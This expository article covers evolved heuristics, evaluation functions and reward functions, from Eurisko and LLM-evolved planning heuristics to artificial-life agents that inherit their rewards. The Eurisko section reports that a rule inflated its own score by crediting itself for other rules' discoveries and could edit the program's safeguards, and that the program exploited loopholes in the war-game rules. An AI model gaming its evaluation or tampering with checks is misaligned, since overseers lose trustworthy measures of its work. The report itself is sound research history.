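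A genetic algorithm creates new rules, and in ZCS it chooses parents by strength. Strength therefore serves as a value when rules compete to act and as fitness when they compete to reproduce. The auction may be less important, since Wilson's *Bid Competition and Specificity Reconsidered* found that competitive bidding did not improve performance in tests on a simplified classifier system.

### Eurisko and the rule that credited itself

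Douglas Lenat's discovery program Eurisko also scored its own rules, but some of the scores depended on records that the rules could edit. Eurisko grew out of AM, an earlier program that explored mathematics by modifying known concepts. Lenat and Brown write in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that some of AM's heuristics suggested what to try and others judged the results for usefulness and "interestingness". Barto, Singh and Lewis's *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* cites AM as an early attempt to give a machine intrinsic motivation. AM stalled because it could not discover new heuristics for the fields it opened up, so Lenat designed Eurisko to modify and test heuristics as it did other concepts.

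Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes Eurisko, a program that gave its concepts and heuristics a *Worth* between 0 and 1,000. Some concepts had two such numbers. For example, while designing fleets for a science-fiction war game, Eurisko lowered an energy gun's Worth as a weapon from 500 to 100, because simulated battles showed that heavy armour made ships immune to it. It also lowered the gun's Worth as a topic for further thought from 500 to 400, after comparisons with other weapons produced nothing useful.

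The game gave each player a trillion credits to spend on a fleet and had more than 100 pages of rules. Eurisko altered a fleet, simulated a battle, and tried to turn the difference between winner and loser into a new design heuristic. The science writer George Johnson says it simulated about 10,000 battles. Most human players entered about 20 large ships with one huge weapon each. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. It won the national tournament in 1981, and a new design won in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules.

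Lenat was part of the selection process. About every 12 hours of computing, he removed heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and thought neither could have won alone.

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues were excited but could not see why it was so valuable. They monitored it and found that whenever another rule made a promising conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat reports that this kind of trick was very hard to prevent, because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code and could have changed any safeguard written there. He finally put a small amount of code where the rest of the program could not modify it.

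H59 could cheat without planning to. Eurisko produced many variants and favoured those with high Worth, so a rule that raised its own Worth would do well whether or not it discovered anything. A better formula for Worth would not have solved the problem, since rules could still have changed the records the formula used. Holland's parasite has no such opportunity, because posting a message does not put food within reach.

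Protecting the evaluator's code from tampering doesn't correct a faulty test. Under the rules of the war game, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat accepted such loopholes because the aim was to win the tournament, and he acknowledged that they had little to do with real naval design. If the aim had been to design a real navy, the same search would have found the same flaws in the simulator and produced a bad fleet.

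Eurisko also had difficulty producing useful variants. When Lenat first let heuristics modify one another, the results were nearly always useless, because each rule contained large blocks of code and almost any change broke them. He gradually divided the rules into smaller, labelled parts, whose average length fell from 60 lines to three, and changes then made sense much more often. In a simulation of biological evolution, he also found that random mutation achieved almost nothing, while mutation guided by heuristics made rapid progress.

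### Language models as a source of variants

A large language model can rewrite a 60-line function in a way that usually makes sense. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, uses this ability in an evolutionary loop. It shows the model some of the best programs so far and prompts it for a better one. A separate evaluator runs and scores the result. In one problem, the evolved code ranked the points of an eight-dimensional grid, and a fixed procedure added them in that order, leaving out any that would complete a line of three. This produced a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, applies the approach to larger programs. One of its heuristics scores the machines available for each job in Google's data centres and recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

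Planning research allows a more direct comparison between these heuristics and ones people wrote, because both can run on the same tasks. In Blocksworld, for example, an arm moves one block at a time until the stacks match a given arrangement. The heuristic estimates how many actions remain. *Greedy best-first search* repeatedly explores from the state with the lowest estimate, and can return to another branch if it gets stuck.

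Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, had a language model write heuristics without giving it any feedback. They gave it the definition of a type of task, two examples, parts of the planner's code, sample heuristics for two other types of task and a checklist of common mistakes. They collected 25 heuristics for each type of task, tested them all on training tasks and kept the one that solved the most. With the heuristics chosen from those DeepSeek R1 wrote, the planner solved 373 of 720 new tasks. The same planner solved 243 with FF, the standard hand-written heuristic, which estimates the remaining work as if actions never undid anything.

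This planner was written in Python and was not built for speed. The best hand-written heuristic in a much faster C++ planner solved 324 tasks, and the best heuristic from conventional machine learning solved 371. The new tasks were also much larger than the training tasks, with up to 488 blocks instead of 29. Model fees for all the experiments came to about $7. The gains were uneven. On Floortile, where robots paint a floor, the R1 heuristic solved four tasks and FF solved ten.

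The model contributed knowledge of programming and some understanding of the tasks. In one type of task, an agent must collect spanners and tighten nuts, and can use each spanner only once. R1's heuristic calculated the distances between locations, assigned the nearest available spanner to each nut, and added a large penalty if there were too few spanners. Corrêa and colleagues note that the model's heuristics for this type of task and for Blocksworld did not use the well-known simple strategies for solving them, although Blocksworld is a textbook example and the model had probably seen many discussions of it.

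Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) repeated the method with a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*. On the same eight types of task, the chosen heuristics solved 449 of 720 tasks, although they had five minutes per task instead of 30. On Floortile, the number solved rose from four to 30. The selection method was the same, so most of the improvement presumably came from the newer model's better candidates.

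The scorer sets the standard that candidate heuristics must meet. A heuristic only guides the search, and the planner checks that every plan follows the rules and reaches the goal. Favorable estimates therefore don't improve a heuristic's score unless they lead to a valid plan. This protects the test better than Eurisko's first arrangement did, provided that the candidate code cannot alter the planner it runs in.

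### Keeping slow and fast heuristics apart

Corrêa and colleagues kept only the best candidate. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*, Gestrin and Seipp (2026) instead fed good candidates back to language models, and looked for heuristics that work on any type of planning task. Their score depends on whether a heuristic solves a task and how quickly. A task solved within one second earns 1 point, and one that runs out of time earns 0. With a limit of 30 seconds, solving a task in ten seconds earns about 0.49, and solving it just before the limit earns 0.25. Counting only solved tasks would hide small improvements, because a heuristic often has to become much better before it solves another task.

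Ranking heuristics by a single score can eliminate a promising approach too early. Gestrin and Seipp sort candidates into a grid by accuracy and speed and keep the best one in each cell, so a heuristic that is accurate but slow to compute does not have to compete with one that is crude but fast. They also maintain three separate populations, which occasionally exchange their best programs.

Each run had 320 rounds and cost between $16 and $33 on average in model fees, depending on how much reasoning the models did. On eight types of task not used in the evolution, the best evolved heuristic solved more tasks than any hand-written one. Runs that started from a heuristic with no useful information did better and produced more varied programs than runs that started from FF. More reasoning mostly reduced the number of programs that failed to compile and had little effect on the quality of the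 rest.

None of these heuristics guarantees the shortest plan. In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026) provide that guarantee by using evolved code only to choose small groups of facts. For each group, the planner solves a simplified version of the task that ignores all other facts. Leaving out facts never makes a task harder, so the shortest solution to the simplified task is never longer than the shortest solution to the real one. The planner combines these estimates so that the total never exceeds the length of the shortest plan, which allows A* search to guarantee finding that plan. A poor choice of facts slows the search but doesn't affect the guarantee. The evolved programs matched or beat the best existing methods on four of seven types of task.

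### Showing the model where its heuristic fails

A language model can learn from a score that a heuristic failed, but not much about why. Pereira and colleagues give the model an example of the failure instead. They test whether a heuristic can guide *hill climbing*, which always moves to a state with a lower estimate and never goes back. A heuristic passes if every non-goal state that the search might reach from the starting state has a neighbour with a lower estimate. If a state has no such neighbour, the test stops and the model receives that state, its estimate and the estimates of all its neighbours.

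In one Blocksworld case, block 1 sits on block 2 and block 3 on block 4, and the goal is to swap the two upper blocks. The model's first heuristic counted two actions for each misplaced block, for an estimate of 4. Lifting either block raised the estimate to 5, because the heuristic added a penalty for the other block being in the way only after the lift. Every available move therefore appeared to lead away from the goal. After repairs, the heuristic accounted for the two blocks obstructing each other and estimated 6 for the starting position, so lifting one lowered the estimate to 5. Six is also the true number of actions, since the arm must put one block on the table while it moves the other.

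| Heuristic | Feedback to the model | Solved with greedy search | Solved with hill climbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FF, written by people | None | 298 | 30 |
| Best of 25 candidates | None | 573 | 430 |
| Repaired using results | The unsolved task and the amount of search | 573 | 412 |
| Repaired using counterexamples | The state where the heuristic failed | Not tested | 623 |

These figures are out of 900 tasks, and the last two rows are averages of three runs. The comparison between those rows is the most informative because both methods let the model revise its work. Feedback about unsolved tasks produced heuristics no better than the best of 25 independent attempts. With counterexamples, the model needed an average of 3.4 programs per run, and its heuristics solved more tasks with a simpler search. But this advantage did not hold in Blocksworld, where the best of 25 candidates solved all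 90 tasks with hill climbing and the repaired heuristics solved an average of 77.

Counterexamples recover some of the detail lost when evolution uses only an evaluation function's total score. But they require a property that a computer can check state by state, and many problems have no such property. Pereira and colleagues could check their property only on small training tasks, with a time limit, so a heuristic could pass and still lack the property on a larger task. This happened in one of 2,700 attempts at the test tasks, in Floortile. In every other unsuccessful attempt, the planner ran out of time.

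## Artificial life: agents that inherit their sense of good and bad

The evolutionary programs described so far all had a scorer, but animals evolve without one. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, simulated a world with no scorer, in which agents learned from an evaluation function they had inherited.

The agents live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores that hunt them, trees to hide in and walls that hurt them on contact. An agent dies when it runs out of energy or health. With enough energy it reproduces, either by copying its own genes with random mutations or by mixing them with those of a nearby agent. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, point out that the experimenters never calculate a fitness score. An agent's fitness is the result of everything that happens to it during its life.

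### An evaluation fixed at birth

Each agent has two small neural networks, and both receive what the agent sees, along with its health and energy. The *evaluation network* turns these inputs into one number for how good the state is. The *action network* chooses a step north, south, east or west. The agent's genes set the starting weights of both networks, but only the action network's weights change during the agent's life.

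The learning signal is the present evaluation minus the previous one. The learning rule makes steps that raise the evaluation more likely in similar situations, and steps that lower it less likely. Samuel's checkers program computed almost the same difference but used it to correct its evaluation, whereas here the evaluation stays the same and the behaviour changes.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt this world and published the settings, many of which are missing from the original paper. In their version, an object next to the agent produces an input of 1. The input falls evenly with distance to 0.5 at four squares, and is 0 beyond that. Suppose an agent inherits a weight of 0.6 for plants, −0.9 for carnivores and 0.5 for energy, measured as a fraction of a full store. Its store is half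 full, and it sees a plant three squares to the east and steps towards it.

| | Plant | Carnivore | Energy | Evaluation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.40 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.65 | |
| After it, nothing new in view | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | +0.10 |
| After it, a carnivore four squares away | 0.50 | −0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 | −0.35 |

In the second row the step counts as a success. The rule uses only the sign of the change, and for a single weight in the action network it amounts to

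Δw = α × sign(change) × (b − p) × x,

where α is the learning rate, x is the input, b is the output the network produced (0 or 1) and p is the probability it had given to a 1. Two such outputs together encode the four directions. If α is 0.05, the odds were even and the output was 1, the weight from the eastern plant rises by 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.017. The program then rehearses the lesson up to 20 times, stopping early if the network produces the same move again. In the third row, the same weight falls by 0.017, although the carnivore may have wandered into view by itself.

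Ackley and Littman's *Generalization and Scaling in Reinforcement Learning* introduced the original version of this rule, which trains each output towards its opposite after a failure.

A player that learns from the change in evaluation gains nothing overall by stepping back and forth between squares four and five of the five-square game. If its reward is the difference between the two squares' values, it gains 1/6 on the way up and loses 1/6 on the way back. If only the sign of the change counts, a player can still gain by repeating a loop, because two small improvements and one large setback count as two successes and one failure.

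An inherited evaluation can still be disastrous. When the agent in the example eats the plant, its energy store fills up, which adds about 0.25 to the evaluation, but the plant disappears, which subtracts 0.6. The agent therefore learns to walk up to food but not eat it, much like the video-game player that climbed the ladder and stalled. If the weight for energy were 1.5 instead of 0.5, eating would raise the evaluation. Agents with the first set of weights tend to starve before they reproduce, so no designer needs to find the better weights.

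### How learned behaviour becomes inborn

Ackley and Littman measured roughly how long populations lasted before dying out. Populations with both evolution and learning lasted longest. Those with only learning lasted nearly as long, and those with only evolution died out much sooner.

The balance between the two changed during a run. In the early generations of populations with both, the genes that made being near food count as good hardly varied from agent to agent, while the genes for the action network's starting weights varied more. Later, the pattern reversed. Mutation keeps altering every gene, so a gene stays uniform only if agents with altered copies leave fewer offspring. At first, an agent had to learn to approach food, and it could learn this only if its evaluation network rated being near food as good. Later agents approached food from birth, so mutations that weakened that rating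 did little harm, and the genes for it began to drift.

Ackley and Littman saw this as a version of the *Baldwin effect*, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin described in 1896. If learning a behaviour helps animals survive, those born closest to having it will learn it fastest and tend to leave the most offspring. Over many generations, the behaviour can become inborn, even though offspring do not inherit what their parents learned.

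Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated the effect in 1987 with a much simpler model, which Mitchell and Forrest describe. Each individual has 20 connections, and its genes make each one present, absent or learnable. Only one of the 2^20 (about a million) combinations is useful. An individual gets 1,000 guesses at its learnable connections, and the sooner it finds the right combination, the higher its fitness.

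Without learning, an individual with 19 correct connections is worth no more than one with none. With learning, being partly right pays:

| Learnable connections (all others correct) | Chance of success per guess | Chance within 1,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 62% |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | Almost certain |
| 0 | Correct from birth | Certain |

Selection can climb this slope one connection at a time. In the experiments, evolution found individuals with every connection correct from birth only when individuals could learn. The effect depends on a task that is hard for evolution alone. It also weakens if learning is too easy, because an individual that learns almost instantly gains little from knowing the answer at birth.

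Hinton and Nowlan's model leaves out how an agent evaluates its own guesses. Batali and Grundy object that the experimenter decided when a guess was right and told the learner to stop. In Ackley and Littman's world, the agents have to inherit something that evaluates how well they are doing.

In longer runs, an agent's evaluation network can go from unreliable to harmful without killing the agent. Ackley and Littman called this *shielding*, because a good inborn action network protects the bad evaluation network from selection. Learning from the bad evaluation can erode the good behaviour so slowly that the agent dies of ordinary hazards first. For example, if the action network gives the right output a probability of 0.99, the factor b − p in the learning rule is only 0.01, so each misguided correction is 50 times smaller than it would be at even odds.

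Drift and shielding make an old population's evaluation networks a poor guide to what its members need. An agent may approach food all its life even though its evaluation network rates food as worthless. Mitchell and Forrest cautioned in 1993 that nobody had fully analysed the Baldwin effect in these runs or measured its strength.

### The experiment repeated 4,000 times

The original comparison had no error estimates or statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran each strategy in 4,000 trials on a 100-by-100 grid. A trial ended when the last agent died or after 2,000 steps.

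| Strategy | Mean survival (steps) | Trials that reached 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, evolution and learning | 1,075 | 479 |
| Neural networks, learning alone | 1,015 | 347 |
| Neural networks with fixed random weights | 905 | 133 |
| Random movement | 864 | 132 |
| Neural networks, evolution alone | 837 | 92 |
| Rule lists, evolution and learning | 1,277 | 902 |
| Rule lists, learning alone | 1,149 | 551 |
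| Rule lists, evolution alone | 1,013 | 254 |

The three original strategies rank in the same order as in 1992, and with this many trials the differences are not due to chance. But evolution alone did worse than both random movement and networks that neither evolved nor learned. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo do not explain this. The short trials probably matter. An agent starts to reproduce only when its energy reaches 60, and uses 50 for each offspring, so a population has time for only limited selection in 2,000 steps. That could explain why evolution did not improve performance, but not why it reduced it.

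The neural results also suggest that evolution and learning depend on each other. Adding evolution lengthened survival by 61 steps in networks that learned but shortened it by 69 steps in fixed networks.

The rule lists did better still, and with learning alone they outlasted neural networks that had both learning and evolution by 74 steps. Each list has two clauses, roughly "if this condition holds, prefer these moves; otherwise, if that condition holds, prefer those". The conditions can hold to different degrees, so the learning rule can adjust them gradually. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo attribute the gain to the better representation of behaviour. However, they also replaced the evaluation network with a rule list, so the gain could partly come from a better learning signal.

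These trials are too short to test the Baldwin effect or shielding. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo note that the original experiment showed such interactions over more than three million steps, 1,500 times the limit in their trials.

### Learning without an evolved evaluation

It is unclear why learning alone helps agents live longer when evolution has not shaped the evaluation network they follow. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo define the strategy as learning during life with "no evolutionary inheritance", but do not say how the evaluation weights are set. Neither do Mitchell and Forrest in their account of the original experiment.

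If the weights are random, learning could help because the experiment counts a population as surviving until its last member dies. Suppose that every agent would live for 800 steps without learning, and that random evaluations lead half the agents to better habits, so that they live for 1,000 steps, and half to worse ones, so that they live for 600. The average life is still 800 steps, but the population now lasts for 1,000. Some random evaluations are bound to be useful. About half, for example, will give energy a positive weight.

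Another possibility is that offspring receive exact copies of their parents' evaluation weights. Evaluations that happened to be good would then spread through the population, so "learning alone" would include a good deal of selection. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by giving every newborn a new random evaluation and recording how long both individual agents and whole populations survive.

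Under either explanation the agents start with an unlearned evaluation, so neither conflicts with the argument that some evaluation must come before learning.

### When health and energy are among the inputs

Batali and Grundy raise a different objection to Ackley and Littman's design. The evaluation network receives the agent's health and energy, which determine whether the agent reproduces and whether it dies. This makes a useful evaluation network easy to evolve, because one that gives both a positive weight and ignores everything else already measures fitness fairly well. The reimplementation keeps these two among its 28 inputs. Of the rest, 24 describe what lies in each direction, one indicates whether the agent is in a tree, and one is a constant.

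The objection correctly describes what the agents are given, but such a simple evaluation would train them poorly in this world. Every step uses 0.3 units of energy, so an evaluation based only on health and energy would fall on every step until the agent ate something. The learning rule would then discourage a step towards a plant as strongly as a step away from it. To guide the agent to food, the evaluation must also assign a higher value to the sight of a plant, and that link has to evolve.

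Energy is also a better measure of survival than of reproduction. In the reimplementation, producing an offspring uses at least half of a full energy store, so an agent that valued only energy would rate reproducing as a large loss. This does limited harm there because reproduction is automatic. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) simulated agents that could learn to mate or to avoid mating, and found that learning worked against evolution. They solved this with a built-in reward for every mating. Learning then kept alive populations that would have died out with evolution alone, although it also shielded poorly adapted agents from selection.

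### Worlds that do not show fitness to the agent

To make the task harder, Batali and Grundy built three abstract worlds, each with 16 states and four actions. The agent sees only its state's number in binary, such as 1100 for state 12. Each state adds −1, 0 or +1 to the agent's fitness, but the agent never receives this value. It has to rely on an inherited evaluation network, and nothing in the input marks any digit as more important than another.

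- In the *count-flip* world, each action flips one of the four digits. States with two ones are good, and states with three or four are bad.
- In *mod-inc*, the actions add 0, 1, 2 or 3 to the state's number, returning to 0 after 15. Every third state is good and every third state is bad.
- In *small-world*, each action moves the agent one to three states ahead, by an amount that depends on both the action and the present state. States 0, 4, 8 and 12 are good, and states 1, 5, 9 and 13 are bad.

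Populations of 60 agents evolved for several hundred generations. In the design closest to Ackley and Littman's, an action counts as correct if the evaluation network scores the resulting state above 0.5. The figures below are the fitness per step after 200 generations, averaged over ten runs. A round of learning is one pass through the 16 states.

| World | No learning | 100 rounds of learning | 500 rounds of learning |
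|---|---|---|---|
| Count-flip | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Mod-inc | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Small-world | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Learning clearly helped only in small-world. The averages include the mistakes that agents make while learning, so a learner must eventually do much better than a non-learner just to match its average. Batali and Grundy attribute the exception to how the problem splits between evolution and learning. A population can evolve a sense of which states are good, and each agent can learn where its actions lead. This split helps when both parts are fairly simple but the combination is difficult, as in small-world. In the other two worlds, the separate parts are about as hard as finding good actions directly.

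Small-world also produced a Baldwin effect. In one simulation with a different design, agents learned to predict the evaluation each action would bring. Agents in generation 400 performed better at birth than agents in generation 20 did at the end of their lives, after 100 rounds of learning.

Another test supports the explanation for the drifting food genes. Batali and Grundy gave each newborn agent random weights for choosing actions, so that it could not inherit any behaviour. Among the agents that learn predictions, evaluation networks then matched true fitness more closely than before. Because good behaviour could not become inborn, selection had to keep the evaluation accurate.

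### Useful errors

Even in small-world, the evolved evaluations were far from accurate. Their correlation with true fitness levelled off at about 0.7 in the design closest to Ackley and Littman's. The errors followed a pattern. One agent that Batali and Grundy examined rated all four good states high and all four bad states low, but it also rated three neutral states (2, 10 and 14) high.

Overrating a neutral state can help the agent, as state 12 shows. From there, the agent can reach only state 13, which is bad, and states 14 and 15, which are neutral. If an accurate evaluation gave 1 to good states, 0.5 to neutral ones and 0 to bad ones, no action from state 12 would score more than 0.5. The learning rule would then mark every action as wrong, and the agent would have no reason to prefer a neutral state to a bad one. The evolved network overrates state 14, which gives the agent a reason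 to go there.

| Present state | States it can reach (true fitness) | Evolved evaluations | State it learns to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 13 (−1), 14 (0), 15 (0) | 0.01, 0.75, 0.00 | 14 |
| 7 | 8 (+1), 9 (−1), 10 (0) | 1.00, 0.26, 1.00 | 10 |
| 11 | 12 (+1), 13 (−1), 14 (0) | 0.98, 0.01, 0.75 | 14 |

The last two rows show the drawback of the distortion. From states 7 and 11, the agent could reach a good state, but it settles for a neutral one because the learning rule treats both as correct. The distortion is therefore a compromise that suits a learner with only two grades, right and wrong. A learner that could use finer differences would need it less.

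The errors may also make the evaluation easier to evolve. All the good states in small-world have even numbers and all the bad ones have odd numbers. The agent's evaluation follows the rule "even is good" for every state except 6, and a network can detect whether a number is even from its last binary digit. An agent with the prediction-learning design had evolved almost the same evaluation.

In a third design, the agent learns a model of where its actions lead and applies its evaluation to the predicted state. These models became less accurate over the generations while the agents' behaviour improved. One agent always predicted a first digit of 1, so it would mistake state 4 for state 12. This error does not affect the evaluation in small-world, because states whose numbers differ by eight have the same fitness. Batali and Grundy suggest that early evaluation networks were so poor that selection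 favoured models whose errors happened to compensate for the networks' flaws. Later evaluation networks had to adapt to the distorted models, and neither network was under pressure to be accurate by itself.

Batali and Grundy conclude that a distorted evaluation has advantages over an accurate one. They support this by examining the choices of individual agents, which explains how the errors help but does not measure the net gain. Giving the same learners an accurate evaluation and comparing their fitness would test the claim directly. Batali and Grundy call any generalisation from three such simple worlds provisional.

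### Rewards for food and movement

In Ackley and Littman's world, inborn behaviour can take over from the inherited evaluation. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, prevented this by giving each newborn a random policy, so that a child inherits its parent's reward function but none of its skill. Their agents move around a walled area by pushing with motors on the left and right sides of their bodies, and eat food by touching it. At each step an agent receives

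reward = w_food × (food eaten) + 0.01 × w_act × (motor force).

A child inherits both weights with small random changes and uses a standard reinforcement learning method to learn how to accumulate the reward. An agent is more likely to die as it ages or runs low on energy, and more likely to have a child when it has more energy. As in the earlier experiment, nobody calculates fitness. Each run began with weights close to zero and lasted about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations.

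Kanagawa and Doya expected evolution to produce a positive reward for food, like pleasure in eating, and a negative reward for movement, like fatigue. The food reward became positive in all five runs, and most of its evolved weights were above 4. The movement reward became slightly negative in three runs but strongly positive in the other two.

The positive reward for movement can exceed the reward for eating. If the weights on movement and eating are both 5, a step with a motor force of 100 brings a reward of 0.01 × 5 × 100 = 5, as much as a meal. That step uses only 0.002 units of energy, while a meal provides 1. Agents ate about once every thousand steps, so such an agent would get nearly all its reward from moving.

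Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a reward for movement helps young agents, which would otherwise have nothing to learn from until they came across food. This is plausible because an agent updates its policy every 1,024 steps and lives for about 6,300 steps on average, so a typical agent gets only about six updates. An agent that learns just to keep moving will at least run into food that is scattered everywhere. But an adult that already knows how to find food wastes energy if it keeps the same reward, and these agents cannot change their rewards as they grow up.

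Changing the food supply changed the rewards that evolved:

| Environment | Reward for food | Reward for movement |
|---|---|---|
| Food scattered evenly | Positive, mostly large | Strongly positive or slightly negative |
| The same, but a larger area | Positive | Either sign, somewhat lower |
| The same, but a smaller area | Slightly positive | No clear tendency |
| Food concentrated in the centre | Almost no change | Almost no change |
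| Concentrated food that moves from corner to corner | Positive | Mostly negative in all five runs |

In the smaller area, agents ate more than four times as much and lived far longer, so a better reward function gave them little advantage. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that when food was in the centre, birthplace mattered more than reward, since children appear near their parents. When the food kept moving, agents had to learn where to look, and moving for its own sake no longer helped.

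In further experiments, agents could also find food that was low in energy or poisonous. The reward for normal food still evolved reliably, but the rewards for the less important kinds were unstable. Selection can set a reward precisely only if errors in that reward reduce the agent's number of offspring.

Batali and Grundy's objection applies here too. People chose the two inputs to the reward, food and motor force, which are the things that raise and lower an agent's energy. Evolution only had to find the sign and size of each weight.

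### Fear, company and rewards that parents revise

*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) extends this approach to a population of prey and a population of predators whose reward functions evolve together. The reward now has terms for seeing predators and for seeing prey, as well as for eating and moving.

In many runs, the prey evolved a negative reward for seeing predators, which resembles fear. Making the predators better hunters strengthened this negative reward. Reducing the food supply had little effect on it, because that made life harder for predators as well as prey. But in some runs, the prey evolved positive rewards for seeing predators and other prey. The reward for seeing other prey encouraged them to form groups, which may have protected them enough to make up for the missing fear. Selection acts on the behaviour that all the rewards produce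 together, so the sign of one reward can be misleading by itself.

In all these simulations, an agent's reward function or evaluation is fixed for life and changes across generations only through mutation and selection. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025), by contrast, parents pass on rewards they have updated from their own experience. Each agent inherits from its mother a set of reward weights and an expectation of how much reward each part should bring over time, and it passes updated versions of both to its offspring. These populations gave up a behaviour that their original rewards encouraged but that threatened their survival, and they responded appropriately to new objects in their world.

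This is the inheritance of acquired characteristics, which Baldwin's theory was meant to avoid. It could let a population adjust faster than mutation allows. But something still has to determine how experience changes the weights, and here it is an updating rule that Bailey wrote.

People also chose the list of things that these agents could find rewarding. *Habitats* (2026) relaxes that limit by evolving short programs instead of weights. Each member of the population consists of a reward program and a policy trained on its rewards. Variation changes only the reward programs. Each new program starts with an untrained policy, while surviving programs keep their trained ones. A program can store information from earlier steps in an episode, so it could, for example, reward an agent's first visit to a place but not its tenth.

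## Searching for the reward that makes a learner succeed

Kanagawa and Doya let rewards evolve in worlds where nobody calculated fitness. Singh, Lewis and Barto had earlier taken a more direct approach in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They chose a learner, a range of environments and a measure of fitness, then tried thousands of reward functions to find the one that produced the fittest agents. The best ones rewarded actions that did not directly increase fitness, such as drinking water and opening empty boxes.

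### The best reward for a particular learner

An animal's food comes from its environment, but its brain produces the reward signal. For this reason, Singh and colleagues think the usual picture of reinforcement learning, in which rewards come from the environment, is misleading for animals. Evolution could have led brains to reward different things, and one can ask which rewards would have been best.

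Their definition needs a learner, a range of environments, a set of candidate reward functions, and a fitness function F that gives a number to an agent's whole life. To test a candidate r, the experimenter draws an environment at random, lets the agent live there while it learns from r, and applies F to the resulting history h. The *optimal reward function* is the candidate with the highest average fitness:

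r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)],

where E is the average over environments and over chance events within a life.

The agent tries to accumulate r and never sees F. One candidate translates fitness directly into reward. If fitness is the number of meals eaten, for example, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each meal. As long as this *fitness-based* reward is among the candidates, the optimal reward can't do worse than it. The experiments test whether the optimal reward can do better.

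### A small penalty for thirst

The first experiment uses a six-by-six grid. Walls divide it into four rooms, which are connected by gaps in the walls. One corner has an endless supply of food and another has water. Their positions vary from grid to grid but stay the same throughout an agent's 75,000-step life. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 on each step, so a drink lasts about ten steps on average.

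The agent uses Q-learning, the temporal-difference method for learning the values of actions. If action a leads from state s to state s′ with reward r, the update is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, b)],

where the maximum is over the actions b available in s′. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes takes a random one.

Each candidate reward function assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 of them. They tested each with several learning rates and rates of random action and counted its best result, so that no candidate lost merely because the settings suited another. The winner was:

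| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The bottom row looks odd because the agent gets more reward for a meal if it is also thirsty. Agents are rarely free of hunger, so Singh and colleagues ignore this row when they measure the penalty for thirst. In the top row, thirst reduces the agent's reward by 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 per step.

Without a penalty for thirst, drinking doesn't immediately improve the agent's reward. The agent can discover that water is useful only after it has drunk, crossed the grid and eaten, and after the meal's value has spread back to the water one step at a time. With the penalty, the reward improves as soon as the agent drinks. Every candidate reward that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst.

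The penalty also has to be small. Suppose a trip to the food brings one meal, worth about 0.5, and leaves the agent thirsty for five steps on the way back. A penalty of 0.04 per step subtracts 0.2 in total, so the trip is still worthwhile. A penalty of 0.4 per step subtracts 2, so the agent does better by staying beside the water. Some candidate rewards produced agents that were rarely thirsty but seldom ate. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only rewards with penalties in a narrow range around that value beat those that ignored thirst.

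### Opening boxes before there is food

In the second experiment, two corners of the grid contain boxes. When the agent opens a box, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open, and any food inside then escapes. The agent therefore has to open a closed box and eat on the next step. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness.

In one version, closed boxes contain food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, a life lasts 20,000 steps and the boxes are empty for the first half, so nothing the agent does in that time can raise its fitness. Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on hunger and on the condition of the two boxes. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, published the full set of winning values:

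| Agent's situation | Best reward, food throughout | Best reward, food in second half only |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

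During the half of its life without food, the agent is always hungry, so it can increase its reward only by having a box half-open, which gives 0.04 more than any other situation it can reach. So it learns where the boxes are and how to open them. When food appears at step 10,000, it immediately starts eating at nearly its full rate, while an agent with the best fitness-based reward first has to discover that the boxes are useful.

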